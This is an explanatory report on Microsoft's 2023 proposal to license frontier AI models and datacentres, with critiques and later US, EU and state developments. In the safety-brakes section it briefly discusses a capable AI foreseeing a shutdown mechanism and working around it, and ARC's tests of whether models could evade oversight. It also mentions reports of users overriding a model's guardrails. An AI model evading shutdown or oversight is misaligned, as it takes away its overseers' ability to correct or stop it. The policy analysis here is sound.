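# Microsoft's 2023 blueprint for governing AI and the international bodies proposed as models

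## What was proposed, by whom and when

In May 2023 Microsoft published a white paper that asked governments to license the most capable artificial intelligence models and the datacentres that run them. In June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published an essay that suggested the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards which states enforce, as a model for international rules. In October Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed a scientific panel on AI safety modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments. These proposals came within a year of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and many of the people who wrote them worked for companies that the rules would have bound.

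### Models, compute and weights

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. Microsoft's white paper *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023) contrasted this with the older practice in which specialists built a separate, smaller model for each job, such as translation, and trained it on many labelled examples. A foundation model instead learns from huge quantities of material, including billions of pages of public text, and can then summarise a speech, search legal files or write computer code. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the example most people had in mind. Microsoft called the few most advanced models "highly capable"; others call them "frontier models".

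Training an advanced AI model takes enormous computing power, or compute, which is measured in operations (FLOP). OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built exclusively for them west of Des Moines, Iowa. According to Smith, the machine has more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, chips that carry out many calculations at once, and ranked among the world's top five supercomputers when it opened in 2020. Running a finished model takes less specialised machinery, but still a lot of it. Because few sites can do the training, several proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.

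Training an AI model produces a long list of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Smith called it "currently trivial" to move weights between countries and argued that domestic rules alone would not be enough.

The proposals differ in legal force as well as content. A licence requires a regulator's approval before an activity can begin, while a voluntary code is not legally binding. A treaty binds states and normally applies to companies only once a government has turned it into domestic rules. Treaties are also slow to conclude, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) put the chance of negotiating and ratifying one in the short and medium term at nil for many AI issues. A single scheme can combine these instruments. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*,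 Smith (2023) asked the G7 governments for a voluntary code whose signatories would write licensing into their national systems.

### Microsoft's position in spring 2023

Microsoft financed, hosted and sold the technology that it wanted governments to license. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), dated Microsoft's investments in the company to 2019, 2021 and January 2023, the last of them a multiyear commitment of several billion dollars. He stressed that Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and did not control the company. He also said that OpenAI distributed the weights of its most powerful models only to Microsoft. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, described OpenAI as "largely beholden to Microsoft", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Both accounts can be true, since a company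 can own the computers its partner uses to train models without having a seat on the partner's board.

The commercial return came through Microsoft's cloud business. Its Azure OpenAI Service let customers build their own products on GPT-4. They sent prompts to a copy of the model on Microsoft's servers and received the answers through an API (application programming interface). Microsoft also had its own applications, including Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot.

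In *Governing AI*, the podcast recording of his launch speech, Smith acknowledged Microsoft's own stake in the proposals, saying "we fit in at every layer". A licensing law would have regulated Microsoft, most clearly as a datacentre operator. In the white paper, Microsoft also offered to help decide which models the law should cover, what applicants must do to get a licence and how to enforce the rules. By then, Smith had shared the proposals with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, who was developing his own regulatory framework, according to the Seattle technology site GeekWire, which cited a Washington Post interview.

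GeekWire also noted that Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on AI governance, which few rivals could match, so a licensing regime might shield established firms from competition. Smith's answer in the speech was that start-ups would continue to build models and applications and that any company could build and operate its own datacentre. This answer covers who may apply for a licence but largely leaves out what compliance would cost a small applicant, which is the core of the objection. A developer that built its own datacentre to avoid renting Microsoft's would need a licence for the datacentre too.

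### The weeks before the blueprint

The white paper drew on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's standards agency, had released on 26 January 2023. NIST developed the framework over 18 months at the request of Congress and received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. The voluntary framework sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage).

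On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. According to the White House (2023) readout, they discussed openness about AI systems, ways of testing them and their security against attack. Officials urged the companies to act in line with the NIST framework. The executives agreed that more safeguards were necessary and, in the readout's terms, committed to further engagement. Microsoft presented several of the promises in its white paper as a response to this meeting.

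Twelve days later Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can withdraw the licence, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He left open whether the agency should be American or global, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported. In his written testimony he was more cautious, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Registration is a much lighter duty, because a company that registers tells the regulator what it is doing without waiting for consent. At the same hearing Marcus suggested a neutral international body for AI safety similar to CERN, the physics laboratory that its European member states fund and share.

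On 22 May Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short post on superintelligence, by which they meant future systems far more capable than any human expert. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) calls for the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by joining one government-backed project or by agreeing a yearly limit on how fast capability may grow. It also calls for research into how to make such a system safe, which the founders described as an open question. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

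The founders proposed that this last body have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether a developer met safety standards, and restrict how widely a model was deployed. It could also track compute and energy use. Companies would first agree to adopt parts of the regime, and individual countries would then impose it. The founders wanted the agency to deal with risks to human existence and leave each country to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

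OpenAI also wanted a high threshold for regulation. It wrote that existing systems carried risks in line with other internet technologies, and that companies and open-source projects below the threshold should face no licences or audits. Smith, at its partner Microsoft, used GPT-4 to illustrate the class of model he thought needed a new regulator. Microsoft's licences could therefore have applied almost at once, while OpenAI's international agency was meant for systems that did not yet exist. This difference makes it hard to treat Altman's Senate testimony, OpenAI's post and Microsoft's blueprint as one industry plan, although they appeared within ten days of each other and Smith endorsed Altman's call by name.

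UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea of an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the Carnegie Endowment. Others doubted the comparison from the start, including Stewart (2023) in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 9 June.

### The five points

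Microsoft released its blueprint on 25 May, three days after OpenAI's post. Its five points were these:

1. Companies and governments should build on existing safety frameworks, NIST's above all, and US agencies should buy AI for critical decisions only from suppliers who attest that they follow it.
2. The law should require "safety brakes", ways of disengaging a system that misbehaves, in AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids, water supply and city traffic.
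3. Legal duties should follow the layers of the technology, with existing law for applications and new licences both for highly capable models and for the datacentres behind them.
4. Developers should be more open about their AI systems, and academic researchers and nonprofit organisations should have affordable access to AI.
5. Governments, companies and non-governmental organisations should form partnerships that use AI against the problems new technology brings.

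Smith told the audience at the launch that the third proposal was the most substantive. The last two required less from legislators, and Microsoft could start much of the work on them by itself.

Smith acknowledged that the public needs to know how AI systems behave, but that many experts think the weights of powerful models must stay secret. He proposed publishing information about the systems while keeping the weights closed. Microsoft promised to publish a yearly transparency report and to keep telling users when they were dealing with a machine. It supported a national register of high-risk AI systems, written for laypeople, and cited Amsterdam's public register of algorithms as a precedent. It also wanted labels on AI-generated video and audio, and on genuine recordings altered with AI. Smith acknowledged that labelling would require new laws.

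Training large models had become so expensive that universities risked falling behind, and Smith noted that OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, had turned to Microsoft in 2019 because of this expense. He thought the public would also lose a check on companies, because academics study how commercial models behave. Microsoft therefore backed the National AI Research Resource, a plan for shared computing and data that a US task force had completed in January 2023, and suggested opening it to universities in allied countries. In the speech, Smith recommended sharing the cost with those allies, since Congress might have less to spend. Microsoft also promised to expand researchers' access to its own and OpenAI's models through an API. Researchers could then have queried the models and studied their answers, but not examined their weights, and their scrutiny would have depended on a service that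 Microsoft ran.

The case for partnerships rested on two precedents. After a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 and streamed the attack online, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and technology companies together in Paris. Two months after the attack, they signed the Christchurch Call, a commitment to keep such footage off the internet. The other was Ukraine, where technology companies had helped defend government systems against Russian cyberattacks. Microsoft had given Ukraine $450 million in money and technology. Smith concluded that partnerships work best when they address a narrow problem, cross borders, and include companies and NGOs.

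His first candidate was faked video and images. Microsoft announced that it would sign the output of two of its image tools with data about its origin, using a technical standard from a coalition that included Adobe, the BBC and Intel. The signature can prove that a picture came from a service that signs its output. Images forged with other tools carry no such signature, so the measure helps honest publishers more than it hinders forgers.

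### From the blueprint to September 2024

In an essay for Europe on 29 June, Smith welcomed the voluntary code of conduct that EU and US officials had announced at the end of May. He also asked for mutual recognition, under which countries would accept each other's safety certifications of AI systems. Microsoft dates two further posts to 21 July, when it set out its own safety commitments, and 12 September, when Smith discussed the elements of a law to regulate AI. By December, an advisory body of 39 experts had given the UN an interim report. The Carnegie Endowment observed in March 2024 that the search for a single global institution had already faded.

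| Date | Document | Author and employer at the time | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate testimony | Altman, OpenAI | Licensing or registration of models above a capability threshold |
| 22 May 2023 | *Governance of superintelligence* | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, OpenAI | An atomic-agency equivalent for superintelligence |
| 25 May 2023 | *Governing AI* | Smith, Microsoft | Licences for highly capable models and their datacentres |
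| 29 June 2023 | Essay on Europe and international governance | Smith, Microsoft | A voluntary international code, mutual recognition and possibly agencies like ICAO |
| 12 September 2023 | Post on a legislative framework | Smith, Microsoft | Legislation to regulate AI |
| October 2023 | Proposal for an International Panel on AI Safety | Suleyman, Inflection AI; Schmidt, formerly of Google; and others | A scientific panel like the IPCC |
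| 2024 | Book on global AI governance | Microsoft | Oversight shared between countries |
| September 2024 | Final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* | UN advisory body on AI | A scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments |

Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024, five months after he and Schmidt proposed the panel, so it was not a Microsoft proposal at the time. The company's own international model in 2023 was the aviation body that Smith had named in June.

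## Licences for powerful models and the datacentres that run them

In June 2023 Smith asked for mutual recognition, which only makes sense if each country already has a way of approving AI systems. He had outlined one a month earlier, in the third point of his blueprint. He divided the AI industry into three layers, with applications at the top, then the models that power them, then datacentres, and he wanted a different kind of rule for each.

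### Existing law, a threshold and two licences

Smith wanted little new law for applications. A bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages must already avoid discriminating by race or gender, he wrote, and it cannot defend itself in court by saying that a machine made the decision. How much harm a model can do depends on the setting, so he thought the agency responsible for each setting should judge the use. The Food and Drug Administration would need staff who can assess AI in clinical trials, and the Federal Aviation Administration would need staff who understand how manufacturers use it to design aircraft. A retailer that built a shopping assistant on GPT-4 would not need its own licence.

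Smith wanted to license only a handful of models, which required a threshold to separate them from the rest. The threshold could be based on compute, meaning the number of operations used in training, or on what the finished model can do in areas that matter for safety and security. Smith called compute a workable but imperfect proxy for capability, and he expected it to become less reliable as developers found ways to train equally able models with less computing. He proposed to start with a compute threshold anyway and replace it with a capability threshold "in short order".

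The switch is also complicated because the two tests apply at different times. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, so a compute threshold can trigger a duty in advance. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until some version of it exists, and Smith wrote that Microsoft had sometimes learned a model's outer limits only after releasing it to a restricted group of users. A regime that relied on capabilities alone would struggle to require notice of a training run, the first duty on his list.

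A new agency would license models above the threshold. The developer would notify the agency before a large training run and assess the risks, especially dangerous abilities or sudden jumps in ability. The developer's staff and outside experts would test the model before release, with several checkpoints along the way. Release could be partial, depending on the remaining risk and how well users and regulators could cope with it. Monitoring would continue after release, and the developer and the agency would exchange information throughout. Smith did not specify what test result should lead to a refusal, how long the agency could take, or what would happen to a developer that went ahead without permission.

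At a Senate hearing in September, Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Smith whether a company would need the licence to train a model, to sell access to it or to use it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, official transcript, 2025). Smith answered that it should mostly be a licence to deploy. The company that makes the model would obtain it, just as Boeing needs the FAA's certificate before United Airlines can fly a new plane. An Office product that only uses the model would not need another licence. For training, he suggested requiring companies to tell an independent authority when a run begins and ends.

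This was milder than the May text, in which he wrote of a licence "to develop or deploy" a highly capable model. If only deployment requires a licence, a company may train a dangerous model, use it internally and store its weights on a server from which someone could steal them, all without the agency's approval.

Smith compared the datacentre licence to the rules for telephone networks and other critical infrastructure. To get a licence, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and the safety design of its systems, and perhaps show that it complied with export controls. Developers of highly capable models would have to use licensed datacentres. A licensed operator would share intelligence about attacks with the developer and the regulator, help enforce export controls, and in some cases check who its customers were. Smith also suggested that operators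 might have to report any use of compute large enough to look like a major training run, so that the regulator could investigate.

Enforcing the model licence depends on this last duty, because a regulator can monitor buildings that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips but not every programmer.

### KY3C

Smith took the idea of checking customers from banking, where the know-your-customer rule (KYC) obliges a bank to verify who its clients are, judge how risky they are and watch their transactions for signs of crime. He extended it into what he called KY3C:

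- **Know your cloud.** The developer of a powerful model must use only licensed datacentres.
- **Know your customer.** For sensitive uses, whichever company deals directly with the customer must know who is using the model. This may be the developer, the maker of the application or the cloud operator.
- **Know your content.** People must be able to tell when AI has produced or altered a video, an image or a recording.

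The customer rule is the hardest of these to apply, because a fraudster may use an application from one company, which rents access to a model from a second, which rents a datacentre from a third. Smith admitted that lawmakers still had to settle which company collects and keeps which data. Smith (2023) was more cautious in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, his written testimony for the September hearing. He suggested that customer checks "might be appropriate" for high-risk or sensitive uses, and acknowledged that lawmakers would have to balance them against privacy and free expression.

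Banks also have an easier task than cloud companies. A payment has an amount, a sender and a recipient, and a bank can look for suspicious patterns in those alone. A cloud operator knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but it may not be able to tell an unlicensed training run from a large scientific simulation without examining the customer's work, which customers expect it not to do. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University who testified beside Smith, feared that governments trying to trace the whole chain of AI development would build surveillance on an unprecedented scale and still fail. Smith answered that banks have lived with KYC for some thirty years and that the rules have done a lot of good without being perfect.

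### Safety brakes

Smith modelled the blueprint's second point, safety brakes for AI that controls critical infrastructure, on the elevator brake. At the New York World's Fair in 1854, Elisha Otis cut his elevator's cable in front of a crowd, and the brake caught the car. City building codes later made such brakes compulsory, and Smith wanted the law to require safety brakes for these AI systems too.

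The government would first decide which AI systems need safety brakes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists 16 critical sectors, but Smith did not want to cover every system in them, since an energy company's customer-service bot, for example, poses little danger. He suggested starting with systems that affect large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, work at least partly on their own, and could do large-scale harm if they failed.

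Developers would have to build in a way of detecting unintended behaviour and switching the system off, while operators would test it regularly and prove that people remained in control. The system could run only in a licensed datacentre, so that there would be a second point of intervention if the first failed. A power company could build its own datacentre and apply for the licence itself.

The elevator comparison is incomplete because a stopped elevator is usually safe, whereas somebody still has to run a power grid after its controller has stopped. A brake on such a system is of little use unless the operator keeps people and equipment ready to take over, which Smith does not mention in his four steps.

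Smith himself raised a different objection, that a system more capable than people might foresee the brake and work around it. He replied that the Alignment Research Center, an outside group that tests models for dangerous abilities, had examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and concluded that neither could evade human oversight or make itself hard to shut down. That evidence covered only models from early 2023, and Smith used it to argue for continued testing.

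William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, offered the senators a simpler rule, that a human should stand between a model's output and any serious harm. This suits medical decisions better than processes that have to react within seconds, for which an automatic switch is a more useful safeguard. Smith conceded in his testimony that few AI systems yet had this kind of control over infrastructure, but he wanted lawmakers to write the rules before that changed.

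### What a fixed threshold catches

Smith's blueprint gave no figure for the compute threshold. US policy later settled on 10^26 operations, a figure that first appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The EU chose 10^25, a tenth as much. The table below shows how long three different machines would need to reach each figure, calculated from assumed round-number chip speeds.

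| Machine | Assumed speed of each chip (operations per second) | Speed of the whole machine | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 chips | 10^14 | 3.8 × 10^16 | about 8 years | about 83 years |
| 10,000 chips | 10^14 | 10^18 | about 116 days | about 3.2 years |
| 100,000 chips | 10^15 | 10^20 | about 28 hours | about 12 days |

The machine with 10,000 chips is about the size of the one in Iowa on which OpenAI developed GPT-4. It performs 10^18 operations a second, so it would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach 10^26 operations. No company would let a training run go on that long, so a threshold of 10^26 would in practice exempt every model trained on such a machine. A company with ten times as many chips, each ten times as fast, could cross the threshold about thirty times a year, and the threshold would then cover models that the company considered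 routine.

Models can also fall below a compute threshold as training methods improve. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this point in June 2023 in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Between 2012 and 2019, they noted, the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44. If the compute needed for a language model fell as fast, then by simple arithmetic a model that took 10^26 operations today would take about 2.3 × 10^24 seven years later, less than a quarter of even the EU's threshold. Faster chips bring ordinary models under the law while better methods let dangerous ones escape it, so a regulator cannot solve both problems by raising or lowering the threshold.

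Smith told Ossoff that something like GPT-4, which may do 10,000 things well, is fairly easy to regulate because only a few companies can afford to build one. He contrasted this with a small open model that an academic might train, which does four things well, one of which helps somebody create a virus that spreads around the planet. A compute threshold would miss the small model. *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, raised the same concern, calling licensing especially insufficient if it covered only efforts above a certain scale.

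The other weakness that Smith conceded in May was that weights are easy to move between countries. Dally told the senators that even a very large model would fit on a big USB drive. He concluded that governments could regulate the use of models but would struggle to regulate their creation, because developers who could not work in the United States would work somewhere else. Smith, answering the same question from Ossoff about international control, thought that coordination was more likely to come from like-minded governments than from global governance, at least in the early years. Until governments coordinate, a national licence protects against a model only as long as nobody steals the weights and no foreign developer trains an equivalent.

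### Whom a licence would favour

Reason (2023), an American libertarian magazine, made the same objection GeekWire had raised about the blueprint, that the cost of compliance shields established firms. It added that large companies can also influence the requirements to raise costs for newcomers. Kapoor and Narayanan described the campaign for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. On the day Microsoft released the blueprint, CyberScoop's *Microsoft urges lawmakers to adopt new guidelines for responsible AI* reported that critics had pointed to Meta as a precedent, since it called for regulation after the Cambridge Analytica scandal had put it under pressure from Congress.

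A defender of licensing can reply that any start-up able to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations can also afford a licence application. At 10^14 operations a second, that much computation takes about 278 million chip-hours. Kapoor and Narayanan cite rental prices of $1.44 to $4.10 an hour for the Nvidia chip that was then standard, which puts the bill between about $400 million and $1.1 billion. This reply weakens as chips improve. If chips ten times as fast rented for the same price, the bill would fall to between $40 million and $114 million, and the cost of compliance would begin to matter to a small applicant. The threshold may therefore stop protecting start-ups within a few years unless somebody adjusts it.

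The charge of regulatory capture is harder to answer, because it concerns who writes the tests. Microsoft had offered to help define both the threshold and the requirements, and in 2023 few people outside the leading companies knew enough about such models to check their advice. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief from Stanford University's HAI institute, proposes mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and outside audits under government supervision, so that officials could learn about the risks and verify the industry's claims without many more staff. The brief also warns that a single AI regulator would overlap or conflict with agencies that already have powers over AI. Smith shared some of this worry. He told the senators that licensing was "indispensable" in certain high-risk cases but would not solve everything, and that nobody should move drug approvals from the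 FDA to a new AI agency.

The FDA is an imperfect model for licensing AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, the Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell use the term approval regulation for systems in which a company must carry out certain experiments and the government's permission depends at least partly on them. They think that simply transferring this method to frontier AI would work badly. A drug company tests one compound for a stated condition, but a foundation model has no stated use, and its users keep finding new uses for it after approval. Smith's provisions for controlled release and continued monitoring respond to this problem, but they make the licence less like the certificate Boeing receives for a finished plane.

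Others would regulate companies instead of licensing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers, regardless of which models they make or what uses they serve. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office. Their approach avoids most of the problems with a fixed compute figure, and it exempts small companies by design, which answers much of the argument about entry barriers. It would also exempt the academic with the small virus model in Smith's example.

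More basically, Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that any government could enforce a licence. They argued that malicious developers would ignore it. Watching datacentres might catch them for a while, but as training became cheaper, the surveillance would have to reach ever smaller computers and need unprecedented cooperation between countries. Their example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, which had taken 60 days to train on 384 chips. They estimated that such a model would cost less than $1 million.

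The Falcon example is weaker against Smith's scheme than against a general ban on building models. At the speed assumed in the table, Falcon's training run used about 2 × 10^23 operations, one five-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold, so its developers would not have needed a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that a high threshold might be more feasible to enforce, but thought it would gain a few years at most. Someone who fears a particular capability, such as help with making a virus, may think those years well worth having if governments use them to prepare.

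The critics' two main complaints also conflict, because a licence that anybody can evade can hardly leave the market to a few companies. Both can be true only if honest developers obey the licence while dishonest ones evade it, and how far that happens depends on how many chips a dishonest developer needs.

### Open models

Some developers publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download, run and modify them. These developers cannot carry out several of the duties on Smith's list, because they cannot restrict the model to approved uses, monitor what people do with it or know who they are. If the agency insisted on these duties, the licence would in effect ban publishing the weights of any model above the threshold. Smith acknowledged in his testimony that the effect on open-source models was among the critical details Congress still had to consider. At the hearing he added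 that Microsoft was building safety systems into its datacentres so that open models could run there without causing harm. These systems help only when people run the models in Microsoft's datacentres.

Kapoor and Narayanan thought that closing off models would make AI less safe. When thousands of applications depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. If many employers screen applicants with the same system, an applicant it rejects once may be rejected everywhere. They also worried that a few companies would decide what chatbots may say and influence users' opinions. They preferred to have a varied group of academics, companies and NGOs develop and examine the most advanced models, though they accepted that open models carry their own risks and need some guardrails.

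The strongest argument for including open models is that nobody can recall published weights. A company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers within hours, but a regulator has to catch the faults in an open model before release. This is a reason to require testing before publication, but not the customer checks and monitoring that open developers cannot perform, and a law could require only the tests. The threshold also exempts smaller open models as long as it stays high relative to ordinary training runs.

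### The datacentre rule and Microsoft's business

The datacentre licence would benefit a large cloud company more directly than the model licence would. Developers of the most advanced models would have to buy computing power from licensed operators or obtain a licence themselves. Much of the cost of meeting a security standard does not depend on a company's size, so it is a smaller burden for an operator with dozens of datacentres than for one with a single site. Microsoft would also have learned when its customers, some of them possibly competitors, were training large models, because it would have had to report large training runs.

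Smith defended licensing datacentres on the grounds that developers could build their own or choose among several licensed vendors. A better defence is that datacentres of this kind are few, expensive and hard to hide, and that a thief who wants a model's weights will probably look for them there. They are also one of the few places where a government that wants to regulate advanced AI can observe activity.

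A law could also address the conflict of interest by requiring operators to report large training runs directly to the regulator and forbidding them to use the information commercially, with penalties for breaking the rule. The blueprint does not include this remedy. Whether Microsoft would have accepted such a condition is unknown, since no government drafted the licence.

### What became of licensing in Congress

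The senators who heard Smith in September 2023 already supported licensing. Four days before the hearing, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had announced a framework for AI legislation. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), an independent body would run a licensing regime and could audit the companies that applied. The framework's own text was looser, stating that companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models should have to "register". According to Akin's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), the requirement also covered models used in high-risk situations, and private citizens could sue.

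Smith called the framework a strong and positive step. He also went beyond his blueprint by asking for licences for "uses in high-risk scenarios" as well as for advanced models. In May he had wanted existing law to deal with applications. He praised the senators for adopting safety brakes, but they meant something different by the term. Their example was a notice telling people that AI was making a decision about them, especially an unfavourable one, whereas Smith had meant a mechanism for shutting down a system that runs a power grid.

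The Senate Judiciary Committee transcript also shows how far licensing was from becoming law. Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft with a chatbot that children of 13 could use. Smith said he was not asking for trust, which was why there should be a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that there wasn't one. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, thought the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and expected it to take small steps. Blumenthal had hoped for legislation by the end of the year, but Congress has still not passed a licensing law.

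President Biden acted without Congress seven weeks after the hearing. His executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report this to the federal government, describe how they protected the weights and share their safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, which partly addressed the problem of small but dangerous models. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them, with a threshold of 10^20 operations a second, the speed of the largest machine in the table. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, which was the closest federal policy came to Smith's customer checks.

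These requirements did not amount to a licence, because a company that had filed its report could continue training and release the model without waiting for an answer. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### The EU and the American states

The EU's AI Act contains more of Smith's scheme than any American law, but it does not require a licence. The Act classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission's AI Office can also add models to this category by decision. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* lists the main duties for developers of these models: testing them against attack, reporting serious incidents and protecting them with adequate cybersecurity. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Microsoft,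 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, and Meta declined.

A developer whose model crosses the EU threshold must notify the Commission but does not need its approval to release the model. The Act does not license datacentres either. In June 2023 Smith noted that the draft contained no explicit know-your-customer requirement, but he argued that companies should adopt one anyway to meet the spirit of the law. Microsoft offered to help its customers do so through its own programme.

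American states began to legislate for frontier models while Congress did not. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model, and to inform the state of critical safety incidents. The law uses the training threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's revoked order. New York followed with its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and also relies on written safety plans and incident reports.

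*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also finds that the strictest state proposals have failed while more moderate ones have passed. The American bills define a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. EU law covers more models and a wider range of harms, including violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure.

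Under these laws, the public and the regulator learn more, and prosecutors can act if a company breaks its own published rules. The company still decides whether to release a model, a decision that Smith's scheme would have given to an agency.

### Whether anyone licenses frontier models today

China has the closest legal equivalent to a licence. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, companies have treated the filing as permission to launch. The requirement applies to modest chatbots as well as the most capable models, because it depends on whether the service is public and could influence opinion, not on how much compute was used to train the model.

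On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created something resembling a licence in the United States without a new statute. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an article in a technology policy newsletter, the order instructs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. Developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the framework, give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and help to choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early. The order uses the kind of capability threshold that Smith hoped would replace compute thresholds, but it covers only cyber capabilities, and the public cannot read the standard.

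Ten days later, the government used a stronger measure. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos model with safety guardrails for public use, and there were reports that users could override the guardrails and produce cyber threats. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from the model, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled access to the most powerful version. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, treats the order and the directive as the clearest signs yet that decisions about who may use frontier models are moving out of open politics and into national security.

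The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls the result the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime". It says the administration decides which standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the company may release it, and that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. This description fits the Fable case better than it fits the text of the order. A developer that declines to take part breaks no law, but after June 2026 it has reason to think the Commerce Department may act against its model anyway.

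*ctrlaireg 26 June 2026* (techieray, 2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. The company argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the export control and emergency economic statutes.

The lawsuit depends on a question that a licensing statute would have had to answer in advance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of how courts might treat model licensing, concludes that constitutional free-speech protection might cover some algorithms and outputs but would not rule out regulation. The greater risks are that an agency may lack the authority it claims and that regulation may violate due process, which requires the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Smith had asked Congress for an independent agency that would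 settle such matters before a company applied. Anthropic instead received its instructions from a cabinet department, under export laws, after the model was already on sale.

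## Aviation, nuclear and physics bodies as models for AI

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, one government decided for customers all over the world. In 2023 several people had proposed international bodies through which countries would share such decisions. Most of the proposals started from an existing organisation, often ICAO for aviation, the IAEA for nuclear energy or CERN for physics.

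### Who proposed which body

Smith recommended only ICAO of the three bodies. He cited it twice in his June 2023 essay, as a precedent for common safety standards and as a model for new agencies, without mentioning the IAEA or CERN. The UK edition of the blueprint, which Microsoft published after Britain's AI safety summit in November, repeats the passage almost word for word. Smith does not appear to have endorsed the IAEA or CERN elsewhere that year. OpenAI's founders made the comparison to the IAEA, and Gary Marcus made the one to CERN.

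Even the aviation idea seems to have been new to Microsoft's public position that summer. In an April submission to a UN consultation on digital policy, Microsoft (2023) asked for AI rules in line with the work of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, but not for a new agency. It also supported UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the Rome Call, a set of ethical principles that began at the Vatican.

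Smith's view of the danger may explain why he chose aviation, since an aviation body suits a technology that people use every day and that can kill them when it fails. On the day of his June essay he gave Euronews an interview, which Pitchers (2023) reported under the headline *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*. OpenAI's founders wanted an agency modelled on the atomic one because they did fear for human existence.

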